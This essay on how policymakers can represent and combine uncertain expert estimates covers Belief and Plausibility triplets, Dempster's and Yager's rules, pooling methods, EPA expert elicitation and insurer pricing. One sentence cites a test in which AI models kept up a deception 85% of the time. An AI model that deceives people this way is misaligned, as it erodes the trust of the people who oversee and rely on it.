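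Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. Only one face in six definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6. This is the *Belief* in a star. Two faces definitely don't have one, so the evidence against a star is 2/6. *Plausibility* is one minus the evidence against:

Plausibility = 1 − 2/6 = 4/6

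The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three hidden faces. If you turned them all over, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the ordinary probability. Both terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

Lohn writes this state of knowledge as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die they are (1/6, 2/6, 3/6). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance:

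p = C / (C + N) = (1/6) / (3/6) = 1/3

This is the share of stars among the faces you have seen.

Very different triplets can correspond to the same ordinary probability. A policymaker who hears an expert give a 25% chance of AI catastrophe can't tell which triplet the expert means. It might be (0.25, 0.75, 0), which leaves no room for ignorance and makes the Plausibility 0.25, or (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), which reflects almost no evidence either way and makes the Plausibility 0.997.

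Lohn applies this to a study of people who disagreed about AI, in which a skeptical group put the probability of catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. The two groups could have had the same Belief:

| | For (C) | Against (N) | Ignorance (I) | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

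In this example, the groups agree about the case for catastrophe, and their 250-fold disagreement is entirely about the case against it. A policymaker who knew this could ask the skeptics what makes them so sure.

But the example shows only that the two groups could have shared a Belief. In Lohn's formula, C can't exceed the probability but can be arbitrarily small, so any two groups whose probabilities are above zero could share a Belief, however much they disagree. Lohn doesn't claim that these two did. He infers from their arguments that the concerned group had substantial evidence for catastrophe in mind and the skeptics had substantial evidence against it.

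### Combining two experts

Lohn then imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur. An analyst who wants to combine their estimates first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

The remaining 0.85 and 0.8 might be ignorance. Lohn compares this to a trial in which a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone of murder. The jury gets a Belief of 0.8 in the accused's guilt, but the other 0.2 doesn't support innocence, because an unreliable witness can still happen to be right. If the experts are like this witness, their triplets are (0.15, 0, 0.85) and (0.2, 0, 0.8). The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so the Belief in catastrophe is 0.32. The Plausibility is 1 because neither expert gives evidence against catastrophe.

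The remainder might instead be certainty that there will be no catastrophe. The triplets are then (0.15, 0.85, 0) and (0.2, 0.8, 0), and the analyst multiplies each part of one expert's answer by each part of the other's:

| | Second expert: catastrophe (0.2) | Second expert: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| **First expert: catastrophe (0.15)** | 0.03 (agree) | 0.12 (conflict) |
| **First expert: no catastrophe (0.85)** | 0.17 (conflict) | 0.68 (agree) |

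The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.68. The conflict is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other weights by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, which gives 0.042 for catastrophe, 0.958 for no catastrophe and 0 for ignorance. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives 0.03, 0.68 and 0.29. The plausibility of catastrophe is 0.042 under Dempster's rule and 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32 under Yager's.

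Lohn also considers an analyst who trusts each expert only 30%. The analyst multiplies the certainties in both triplets by 0.3 and counts the other 0.7 as ignorance, giving (0.045, 0.255, 0.7) and (0.06, 0.24, 0.7). The two rules then nearly agree, because little conflict remains.

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Belief (Dempster) | Plausibility (Dempster) | Belief (Yager) | Plausibility (Yager) |
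|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Mostly ignorance (experts 30% reliable) | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The experts' answers are the same in every row, yet the Belief varies about tenfold and the Plausibility more than twentyfold. Most of this variation comes from how the analyst interprets those answers. An analyst using the method therefore has to ask the experts what they meant, and shouldn't construct triplets from probabilities they have already given.

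### Problems with the numbers

Lohn's formula for probability, C / (C + N), fails when there is no evidence against an event. An expert with the triplet (0.15, 0, 0.85) has weak evidence for catastrophe and is otherwise ignorant, but the formula gives 0.15 / 0.15, a probability of 1. Even (0.001, 0, 0.999) gives a probability of 1. If the expert knows nothing, the formula divides zero by zero. Such inputs are plausible, since Lohn uses (0.15, 0, 0.85) himself.

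The formula assumes that the unknown evidence would resemble the known evidence. This may be reasonable for the hidden faces of a die, but much less so when very little of the evidence is known. An analyst could instead split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, so that p = C + I/2. In Lohn's example, the skeptics' triplet would then give a probability of about 25% and the concerned group's about 50%, and most of their disagreement would disappear. Splitting the ignorance isn't clearly better, because it assigns a 50% probability to any disaster nobody has studied.

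The same problem affects Dempster's rule. Lohn notes that its answer of 0.042 matches the one from Bayes' rule. The match depends on treating 50% as the neutral starting point. In odds, the calculation is

(0.15/0.85) × (0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.044, or a probability of 4.2%

Suppose the two experts used separate evidence to reach estimates of 15% and 20% for the probability of catastrophe. If both had started at 50%, each found evidence against catastrophe, and together they should be more doubtful than either alone. If both had started at 1%, each found evidence for catastrophe. Bayes' rule then requires multiplying their odds and dividing by the starting odds of 1/99, which gives odds of about 4.4 and a probability of 81%. The combined estimate therefore depends on the experts' starting probabilities, which nobody asked them for.

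#### Shared evidence

Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent, but AI experts mostly read the same papers and hear the same arguments. If ten experts each report (0.15, 0, 0.85) because of the same worrying paper, Dempster's rule counts that paper ten times and gives a combined Belief of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.80.

Lohn acknowledges this and recommends a different method for experts who have interpreted the same evidence. Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of each part of the triplets and rescales the results to add up to one. For the two experts with 30% reliability, it gives (0.052, 0.248, 0.7), which is between their two answers, and it would leave the ten identical experts at 0.15. But it works badly when experts report zeros. If one expert reports (0.15, 0, 0.85) and the other (0.2, 0.8, 0), the only part that both put above zero is certainty of catastrophe,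 which becomes 1 after rescaling even though neither expert put it above 0.2.

Real experts share some but not all of their evidence, so neither method fits them exactly. Cattaneo's *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* proposes another rule for when independence is doubtful, which minimizes conflict and otherwise commits to as little as possible. It may be safer, but an official would have to take one more choice on trust.

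#### More guesses

The triplet also requires experts to estimate numbers they may know even less about than the probability. For example, Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction of the necessary information they have. Nobody has a list of everything that would determine whether AI causes a catastrophe, so any answer is a guess. When C and N are both small, a slight change in that guess changes the probability a lot. If C is 0.001, Lohn's formula gives a probability of 50% when N is 0.001, 25% when N is 0.003 and 10% when N is 0.009. Few people could tell those three values of N apart, so reporting them to three decimal places would add the kind of false precision the proposal is meant to reduce.

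Lohn describes Belief and Plausibility as attempts to "quantify the unknowable", just as probabilities are, and tells policymakers to be as skeptical of them as of probabilities. He calls the variety of combination rules, some of which give strange results, an important shortcoming. He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have had more practice with. His main aim is clearer communication, and he allows that probability may turn out to be the best tool.

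### Pearl's criticism

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to bring probability into artificial intelligence, raised a more basic objection decades earlier. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence *proves* a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. An engineer with a broken circuit normally wants to know how likely a part is to be faulty. The probability that the evidence proves it faulty may be much smaller, and replacing parts on that basis could be wasteful. In *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, a message from 1999, Pearl called the name "belief function" somewhat misleading for this reason. A minister who hears that the Belief in a catastrophe is 0.001 could easily mistake it for a very low probability of catastrophe, when it may only reflect a lack of proof.

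Pearl also showed that the gap between Belief and Plausibility is an unreliable measure of ignorance. In a well-known puzzle, one of three prisoners will be found guilty, and each is equally likely. The first prisoner asks the jailer to name another prisoner who is innocent, and the jailer names the second. If the third prisoner is guilty, the jailer had no choice. If the first is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how the jailer would choose. The probability that the first prisoner is guilty could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2.

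Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 1/2 and a Plausibility of 1/2. The gap between them has disappeared, as if no ignorance were left, although nobody has learned how the jailer chooses. The rule would also give 1/2 if the jailer had named the third prisoner, so the Belief in the first prisoner's guilt rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the jailer says. An agency that made decisions this way could pay for a study that would raise its estimate whatever the result.

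Lohn quotes Pearl's view that Belief and Plausibility offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But Pearl's next sentence says that the available methods for combining evidence can't use that richness, and that simpler methods challenge them. Pearl's objections mostly concern those methods, so they are much weaker objections to asking experts about the evidence on each side.

### Using a distribution instead

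Many statisticians would reply that Lohn doesn't need a new theory, because a probability distribution can already represent ignorance. For Lohn's die, suppose each hidden face is equally likely to have a star or be blank:

| Stars on the die | Chance of this | Chance of rolling a star |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 2/6 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 3/6 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 4/6 |

The lowest and highest values in the last column are Lohn's Belief and Plausibility. The table also shows how likely the values between them are. The average gives a single probability of 5/12, or about 42%, for anyone who has to bet now. The table can also show how more research would change that estimate. Turning over one hidden face would move it to 50% if the face had a star and to 33% if it didn't.

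Friedman and Zeckhauser define their three components from the same kind of distribution. Reliability is how close the distribution is to the one the analyst would have reached from the same evidence without earlier assumptions. The range of reasonable opinion is the distribution's spread, and responsiveness is how much the distribution might move after more study. The distributions for the tested coin and the unstudied treaty both average 50% but have very different shapes.

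Lohn answers that a distribution requires assumptions that the evidence rarely justifies. That is true of the die, because there is no evidence that half the hidden faces have stars. If only one hidden face in ten did, the chance of rolling a star would be about 22% instead of 42%. But the official can easily see this assumption, change it, and compare the results. Lohn's rules also require assumptions about what the experts' remainders mean and whether their evidence is independent, and a policymaker is less likely to notice them.

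Belief and Plausibility may also not be enough to settle a decision. Suppose a safety rule is worth adopting whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. A minister given a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997 can't tell whether to adopt it, because the threshold lies between the two values. The wide gap accurately reflects that the evidence hasn't settled the matter, but the minister still has to choose, so someone will have to judge where in the gap the probability lies.

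The most useful part of Lohn's brief doesn't require this mathematics. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Experts can answer in words, perhaps citing, as Lohn does, a test in which AI models kept up a deception 85% of the time, then admitting that they don't know when a model would start deceiving people outside a test or how society would respond. A policymaker could question that answer much more easily than a triplet.

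## Showing disagreement among experts

The way an analyst combines experts' answers can hide a disagreement that an official needs to ask about. Suppose an engineer thinks a flood will reach either 2 or 4 meters, depending on whether a gate upstream holds, and gives each height a 50% chance. In another town, one engineer is sure the flood will reach 2 meters and another is sure it will reach 4. If an analyst averages their two forecasts, the result is the same as the first engineer's forecast, a 50% chance of each height.

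*Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes imprecision, where experts agree on a range, from conflict, where each expert gives an exact figure and the figures differ. If a town's only engineer gives a range for the risk posed by a gate, the official should send someone to inspect it. If two engineers give different exact figures, the official should ask each what the other has got wrong, because at least one of them is mistaken.

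### Why experts disagree

Experts can give different probabilities for several reasons, and an official can respond to each one differently. The examples here are about the chance of a pandemic.

| Source of disagreement | Example | What the official can do |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | One expert counts any outbreak with 10,000 deaths, another only those with a million | Ask both about the same outcome by the same date |
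| Evidence | One expert has seen unpublished laboratory results | Have the experts share what they know, then ask again |
| Models | Two models of how the virus spreads treat air travel differently | Ask for the result under each model |
| Weight given to theory | One expert trusts an argument about how the virus could mutate, another trusts the record of past outbreaks | Ask each what observation would change their mind |
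| Values | One expert rounds up because missing a pandemic is worse than a false alarm | Ask for the probability without a safety margin |

Differences in definitions are the easiest to check and should be checked first, since the experts may not actually disagree. Differences in values are harder to notice because a probability doesn't show them separately. An expert who rounds a probability up for safety has made part of the official's decision, and an official who then adds a margin of safety counts the same caution twice.

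### Twelve experts on air pollution

The Environmental Protection Agency has tried reporting experts' differing judgments without combining them. In 2002 the National Research Council advised the agency to interview experts formally where data were scarce or conflicting. The agency did this for the effect of fine airborne particles on death rates, because prevented deaths made up 85% to 95% of the dollar benefits in several of its major analyses.

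EPA's *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006) describes the method. A consulting firm, Industrial Economics, recruited 12 experts through nominations from other scientists and a health research institute. It sent them more than 150 papers and held a workshop on the evidence. Two interviewers spent about eight hours with each expert. They asked for a distribution, rather than a single number, for how much annual adult deaths would fall if the average concentration of fine particles fell by 1 microgram per cubic meter. They also pressed each expert to consider evidence for the opposing view.

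Afterward, the team showed the experts everyone's answers without names. It did not try to get them to agree, and only one expert changed any figures in a distribution. Roman and colleagues published the findings in 2008 in *Expert Judgment Assessment of the Mortality Impact*.

Ten of the twelve experts put the probability that fine particles cause premature death at 90% or more, while the other two said 70% and 35%. Their median estimates of the fall in deaths ranged from 0.7% to 1.6%. Nearly all their distributions were wider than the statistical error in the most influential studies, so an official who saw only a study's confidence interval would have thought the effect was more certain than the experts did.

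The experts' answers were hard to compare because five included their doubts about causation in their distributions and seven kept those doubts separate. For example, an expert who expects a 1% fall in deaths if particles are harmful, and sees a 35% probability that they are, could report 1% with the doubt left out or an average of 0.35% with it included. EPA therefore graphed the two groups separately and printed each expert's probability of causation under the graph.

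The experts relied mostly on the same two long-running studies but differed over how uncertain the studies were and how strongly the evidence supported causation. One expert also thought there might be a threshold, a concentration below which the particles do no harm. EPA later included the interviews in a collection of scientific opinion on that question, *Summary of Expert Opinions on the Existence of a Threshold* (2010).

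In a pilot study with five experts, the agency published a combined distribution that weighted them equally, but it left this out of the full study. One reviewer of the pilot had warned that none of the experts might endorse the combined distribution. The agency's science advisers wanted it to examine the reasons for any disagreement before considering whether to combine the answers. The team had also chosen its panel to cover the full range of respected opinion, so the panel didn't reflect how common each opinion was, and equal weights could have given a rare view too much influence.

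The team considered weighting the experts by their performance on test questions with known answers, but doubted it could write questions that were fair to both epidemiologists and toxicologists.

Leaving out the combined distribution probably made little difference, since no single expert's answers changed the pooled result by more than 8% in a simplified calculation of benefits. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) report in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the agency used the interviews in dozens of regulatory analyses. Similarly, the agency presented a separate estimate from each of two key studies of particles and death rates, and noted that readers shouldn't average them because nobody knew which was more likely to be right.

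### Pooling five estimates

Pooling means combining several experts' estimates into one number. The choice of pooling method matters much more when the estimates differ by orders of magnitude. For example, five experts might put the probability of a disaster at 0.0001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, making the highest estimate 500,000 times the lowest.

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average:

(0.0001 + 0.1 + 1 + 10 + 50) / 5 ≈ 12.2%

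The median is the middle estimate, 1%. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability to odds, such as 1 to 9 for 10%, and averages the logarithms of the odds. With logarithms to base 10, the calculation is

(−6 − 3 − 2 − 0.95 + 0) / 5 ≈ −2.39

and 10^−2.39 gives odds of about 1 to 245, or a probability of 0.4%. Unlike Dempster's and Yager's rules, these methods need only one probability from each expert.

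An analyst could truthfully tell a minister that "the experts' combined estimate" is 12%, 1% or 0.4%. Leaving out one expert changes the answers again:

| | All five experts | Without the lowest | Without the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.2% | 15.3% | 2.8% |
| Median | 1% | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 3.2% | 0.1% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the most worried expert, who contributes 10 of its 12.2 percentage points. If the least worried expert lowered their estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 billion, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 0.4% to about 0.06%. If that expert said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others estimated.

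The median is the least sensitive to extreme answers. The most worried expert could switch from 50% to 99% without changing it. This protects the official from a careless or exaggerated estimate, but it also means a well-founded warning gets no extra influence.

#### What each method assumes

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each method gives the correct probability. The arithmetic mean is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and the analyst doesn't know which. If each of the five experts has a 1 in 5 chance of using the right model, the probability of disaster is the average of their five answers. An analyst who trusts some experts more can use a weighted average. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. The arithmetic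 mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who are reading the same evidence. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets this method as averaging the experts' evidence instead of their probabilities. On that view, moving from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million takes about as much evidence as moving from 50% to 1 in 1,000, so a very low estimate reflects a lot of evidence and should have a large influence on the result. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes a similar point with an example in which two experts put the probability of an outcome at 36% and 5%. The arithmetic mean is 20.5%, but geometric pooling across all the outcomes in the example gives 15%, which is closer to the lower estimate.

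This argument assumes the low estimate reflects a lot of evidence. An expert who says 1 in a million may have studied the question for years or may just find the disaster hard to imagine. An analyst should find out which before letting that expert's estimate lower the result about eightfold.

Tammet and colleagues also cover multiplying the odds. As with Lohn's two experts, this requires independent evidence and a known starting probability. For the five experts, it gives about 1 in 900 billion if they all started at 50%, and about 1 in 9,000 if they all started at 1%. Few panels have evidence that independent, so this method will usually be a bad choice.

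The differences between pooling methods are easy to overlook because the methods often nearly agree. If two experts give estimates of 30% and 80%, the arithmetic mean is 55% and the geometric mean of odds is 57%. An analyst who has only pooled everyday forecasts may not expect the choice of method to change an answer thirtyfold.

#### When expected losses decide

Suppose the disaster would cost $50 billion and a precaution costing $1 billion would certainly prevent it. The precaution is worth buying if the probability of disaster is above 2%, its break-even probability. The expected loss is about $6.1 billion using the arithmetic mean, so the official should buy the precaution. It is $500 million using the median and about $200 million using the geometric mean, so in both cases the official should not buy it.

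An official who weighs expected losses and can't tell which expert is right has good reason to prefer the arithmetic mean. Expected loss is proportional to probability, so averaging the losses under the five experts' estimates gives the same $6.1 billion. Even a 1 in 20 chance that the most worried expert is right adds 2.5 percentage points to the probability, enough on its own to justify the precaution. The median and the geometric mean leave out most of this danger.

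But with an arithmetic mean, one person's opinion can decide a billion-dollar question. Equal weights assume that all five experts deserve equal trust, and that assumption is only as sound as the reasons for inviting them. If the most worried expert is probably overreacting to evidence that everyone has seen, the mean is too high. The official should therefore see how the answer changes when that expert gets less weight. Here, the mean is still 2.8% with that expert left out, so the precaution is still worth buying.

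### What pooling gains and what it hides

Accuracy is a strong argument for pooling experts' estimates, because some of their individual errors cancel out. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collected forecasts from more than 20 teams and combined them by taking medians. Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff (2025), in *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts*, cite evidence that the combined forecasts of deaths were better calibrated than most teams' own, meaning that outcomes fell inside their stated ranges about as often as they should.

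Tammet and colleagues also cite forecasting tournaments in which analysts improved the scores by averaging the logarithms of the odds and then moving the result further from 50%. This adjustment would be risky for a rare disaster, because doubling the average logarithm for the five experts would cut their pooled estimate from 0.4% to about 1 in 60,000. The tournaments and the CDC's forecasts concerned events that people could soon check, so they are weak evidence about how to pool estimates of rare disasters.

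Pooling also makes expert advice easier to use. A cost–benefit calculation requires a single probability, so an official who gets five must reduce them to one, perhaps by choosing the most convenient. The restaurant investors who saw two conflicting surveys acted as if they had seen no survey at all. An analyst who supplies a pooled figure, along with the method and the separate estimates, at least shows how the estimates were combined.

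The main drawback of a pooled number is that it hides minority views, so it can overstate how closely the experts agree as well as how precisely the risk is known. A minister who hears "1%" can't tell whether all five experts gave about 1% or one of them gave 50%. A minister who hears "12%" may believe that the experts agree on that figure, although none of them gave one between 10% and 50%.

The result also depends on which experts the analyst invited. If the analyst had invited two more who said 0.0001%, the arithmetic mean would have fallen from 12.2% to 8.7% and the median from 1% to 0.1%, without any new evidence. Readers can spot this problem if they see the individual estimates, but not if they see only a pooled figure.

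Asking the experts to agree on a number doesn't solve the problem. The EPA's team rejected this approach for the fine-particle study because it saw little chance of agreement and wanted to stop any one person from dominating the group. It also cited research suggesting that discussion can make experts more overconfident. A consensus figure may therefore look firmer than the experts' separate opinions.

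### Showing every forecast or only one

Yang and colleagues compared how readers use a full set of forecasts and a pooled one. In April 2021 they showed 309 American adults forecasts of COVID-19 cases in a county and asked them to advise friends on whether to send an unvaccinated child back to school. The friends would accept up to 300 new cases per 100,000 people. One group saw ten CDC teams' forecasts, another saw one forecast based on the medians, and a third saw both displays.

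Two of the ten teams had predicted unusually high numbers. People who saw only the ten forecasts gave wider ranges for the number of cases, averaging 414 from bottom to top, compared with 256 for people who saw only the pooled forecast. The difference was statistically significant on some tests but not on others. Their advice was also more cautious:

| First display | Advised sending the child to school |
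|---|---|
| Ten separate forecasts | 37.5% |
| Pooled forecast | 49.0% |
| Both | 55.4% |

The researchers then gave the first two groups the display they had missed. People who had started with the ten forecasts narrowed their ranges, and people who had started with the pooled forecast widened theirs. The three groups' estimates no longer differed significantly, but their advice still did. People who had seen the ten forecasts first remained the most cautious, perhaps because they didn't want to contradict what they had just recommended. An official who forms a view from one display may also keep it after seeing the other.

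In a second experiment, 316 people advised on whether to vaccinate a child against flu. Everyone saw the same ten forecasts, either in random order, sorted by the width of their ranges, or sorted by their central estimates. Sorting by width made the outliers stand out, and people who saw that order gave ranges averaging 839 wide, compared with 657 for random order and 712 for sorting by central estimate. The order made no significant difference to their advice, since more than 90% of every group recommended the vaccine. Once the researchers added the pooled forecast, the estimates no longer differed significantly between groups.

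Yang and colleagues recommend showing both displays together by default. That seems sensible, and participants found the combined display about as helpful as the simpler ones. But the participants were members of the public, and all the outlying forecasts were high. An unusually low forecast might make people less cautious, but the experiments didn't test this.

Research on other hazards is also less consistent. In studies that Yang and colleagues review, people shown many separate hurricane paths expected less damage and perceived less uncertainty than people shown a single cone. Flood experts shown separate forecasts were more likely to wait before ordering an evacuation. So showing disagreement doesn't always make readers more careful, and in a fast-moving disaster it may delay officials.

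### How insurers price disagreement

Insurers must price uncertain risks, which makes them a useful comparison for regulators. Cabantous and colleagues surveyed 80 people at American insurance companies, nearly two-thirds of them actuaries. They asked what yearly premium each person would charge, before administrative costs, to cover a home against fire, flood or hurricane damage costing $100,000. Two firms that model such risks had supplied the probabilities. Either both firms estimated 1%, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or one confidently estimated 0.5% and the other 2%.

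At a probability of 1%, the expected loss is $1,000 a year. These are the average premiums for a one-year contract, using geometric means to limit the influence of a few very high answers:

| | Agreed 1% | Agreed range | Conflicting estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

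The insurers charged about 25% more for the agreed range than for the agreed 1%, and about 30% more for the conflicting estimates. Cabantous and colleagues conclude that insurers dislike uncertainty about a probability, but simply averaging 0.5% and 2% could explain most of the increase. The average is 1.25%, which makes the expected loss $1,250. The average markup over that loss is 28% for the range, the same as for the agreed 1%, and 33% for the conflicting estimates.

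The researchers checked for averaging and still found a significant effect. But they put the averaged expected loss at $1,125, which is too low, so the check doesn't settle the question.

They had also expected insurers to charge more when the firms disagreed than when the firms agreed on a range. With all three hazards taken together, the difference was under 5% and could easily have been due to chance. For fire, the insurers charged significantly less when the firms disagreed, while for flood and hurricane they charged somewhat more, but not significantly. The study therefore gives no general reason to think that professionals treat open disagreement as worse than a shared range. *Aggregating imprecise or conflicting beliefs* (Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker, 2012) reports two further experiments in which people combining such estimates departed from standard decision theory in the same ways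 as people making other choices with uncertain probabilities.

Disagreement had a clearer effect on what the insurers thought of the modeling firms for fire. All the insurers considered the firms competent when both estimated 1%, but only 60% did when the estimates conflicted. The share who thought at least one firm had done its work badly rose from 15% to 44%. These opinions did not change significantly for floods or hurricanes.

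This is probably because insurers have plenty of data on house fires and expect experts to agree about them. About 72% found conflicting fire estimates unusual, while 15% found the agreed estimate of 1% unusual. For hurricanes, 52% found it unusual for two firms to agree on an exact figure, and fewer found a conflict unusual. An analyst who reports a disagreement should therefore tell the official whether experts on that subject normally disagree, so the official doesn't mistake an ordinary scientific dispute for poor work.

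## Whether to withhold a number that is too uncertain

An analyst who considers an estimate too uncertain can withhold it instead of giving officials a pooled figure, a range or a confidence rating. The Environmental Protection Agency withheld its estimates of the health benefits of cleaner air in 2026. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, want governments to stop relying on numerical estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity.

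### The turbine rule

In January 2026 the agency set new limits on nitrogen oxides from newly built gas turbines, most of which generate electricity or move natural gas. Nitrogen oxides help form ozone and fine particles. To put a dollar value on cutting nitrogen oxide emissions, analysts usually estimate how many tons a rule prevents, how much this cleans the air people breathe, how many deaths and illnesses the cleaner air avoids, and what people would pay to avoid them. For deaths, the last step uses the value of a statistical life. If people will pay an average of $10 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, that value is $1 million.

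EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) reports emissions in tons but gives no dollar value for reducing fine particles and ozone. It states that past practices "often provided the public with a false sense of precision" about that value, and that EPA will not give one "until the Agency is confident enough in the modeling to properly monetize those impacts". It also describes the pollutants' health effects without estimating the number of deaths or illnesses.

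| | What the agency reported |
|---|---|
| Compliance costs where limits became stricter | $19.4 million |
| Savings where limits became looser | $53.2 million to $106 million |
| Net change in nitrogen oxides in 2027 | Rise of 41 to 88 tons |
| Net change in nitrogen oxides in 2032 | Fall of 15 to 296 tons |
| Extra ammonia in 2032 | 54 tons |
| Deaths and illnesses | Words only |

The dollar figures are present values, discounted at 3% a year. The yearly tons add up to between a fall of 765 tons and a rise of 220 by the end of 2032. The agency was therefore willing to publish a range that doesn't show whether the rule will reduce pollution over the period.

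The agency's best argument was about a shortcut called benefit per ton, which multiplies the tons emitted by a national average value per ton. A ton released upwind of a city harms more people than a ton released in a sparsely populated area, so the average can be badly wrong for a particular group of turbines. The agency also doubted the size of health effects where the air already meets the legal standard. It objected, too, to its own past practice of publishing point estimates "instead of just ranges or only quantifying emissions".

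The EPA estimated that its 2024 proposal would have long-term health benefits of up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. That estimate doesn't apply to the final rule, which Issues in Science and Technology's *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* describes as weaker than the proposal, and readers had no new figure for the final rule.

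### Hubbell and Krupnick's reply

Hubbell and Krupnick replied the same month. Hubbell had led the team that built the agency's software for estimating health benefits, so the reply is partly a defense of Hubbell's own work. They point out that the software routinely produces distributions for both the health effects and their dollar value, and that the agency had published such ranges for decades. The agency had also tested how the estimated benefits changed under other assumptions, such as a different discount rate.

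If the agency's mistake was to print a point estimate beside the range, it could have printed the range alone, though its own guidelines recommend printing both. Doubt about the value of a statistical life isn't a reason to leave out the number of deaths either, because analysts count deaths before they assign them a monetary value.

Hubbell and Krupnick also reject the idea that the legal standard separates safe air from harmful air. The law requires an "adequate margin of safety", and deciding how much is adequate is a policy choice. When the agency tightened the standard in 2024, it cited continuing evidence that deaths rise in proportion to fine particle concentrations, with no safe threshold, though it acknowledged more uncertainty at low concentrations. Earlier analyses had dealt with this uncertainty by showing how much of the benefit came from air above the standard and how much from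 air below it, so an official who distrusted the estimate for air below the standard could ignore it.

The agency has a point about what the public saw. Hubbell and Krupnick quote its 2024 press release, which cited "up to" 4,500 fewer premature deaths and "up to" $46 billion in net benefits in 2032. The sentence gave the top of each range without the bottom. The Institute of Medicine committee found the same fault in the agency's summaries. Adding the lower figures to the sentence would have fixed it.

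The treatment of costs is much harder to defend. Hubbell and Krupnick note that the analysis spends only a few lines on cost uncertainty and never quantifies it. The range of savings in the table comes entirely from assuming that companies will build between two and four turbines of a new, efficient type every five years. The savings also include 30 years of fuel savings for each turbine, while the compliance costs stop in 2032. The agency still reported the net savings to three significant figures, as $33.8 million to $87.0 million.

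Hubbell and Krupnick argue that if officials can't compare avoided deaths with costs, they will tend to issue rules that are too weak. An agency spokesperson told Axios that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering" (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). That may be true of the officials who wrote the rule, but anyone who calculates the net benefit from the published table gets the same answer whether a benefit is left blank or entered as zero.

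#### What the agency could have done instead

Even without a dollar value for health, the agency could have calculated how harmful the pollution would have to be to change the answer. Take the part of the rule that loosens limits for efficient turbines. At the low end of the agency's assumption, each year's new turbines save $14.33 million in fuel over their lifetime and cost $3.91 million more to build, for a net saving of $10.42 million. They also emit 47 extra tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If they do so for 30 years, and the analyst discounts later harm at the same 3%, the total is equivalent to about 921 tons today:

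$10.42 million / 921 tons ≈ $11,300 per ton

Leaving other pollutants aside, this part of the rule costs the country more than it saves if a ton of nitrogen oxides does more than about $11,300 of harm. At a 7% discount rate, the break-even value is about $9,000. Assuming four turbines instead of two doesn't change either figure, because the savings and the pollution both double. If a life is valued at $10 million, $11,300 a ton means roughly one death for every 900 tons. An official could ask a scientist whether the real figure is likely to be higher or lower, and the scientist wouldn't need a precise estimate to answer.

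### Circular A-4 and what has happened since

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) asks agencies, in its Circular A-4 guidance on analyzing rules, to report estimates that reflect "the full probability distribution of potential consequences" and, where possible, to give upper and lower bounds as well as a central estimate. For important benefits that analysts can't value, it suggests the kind of break-even calculation above. OMB adds in a memo that rules with an impact of more than a billion dollars need a formal probability analysis, but the turbine rule is far below that threshold.

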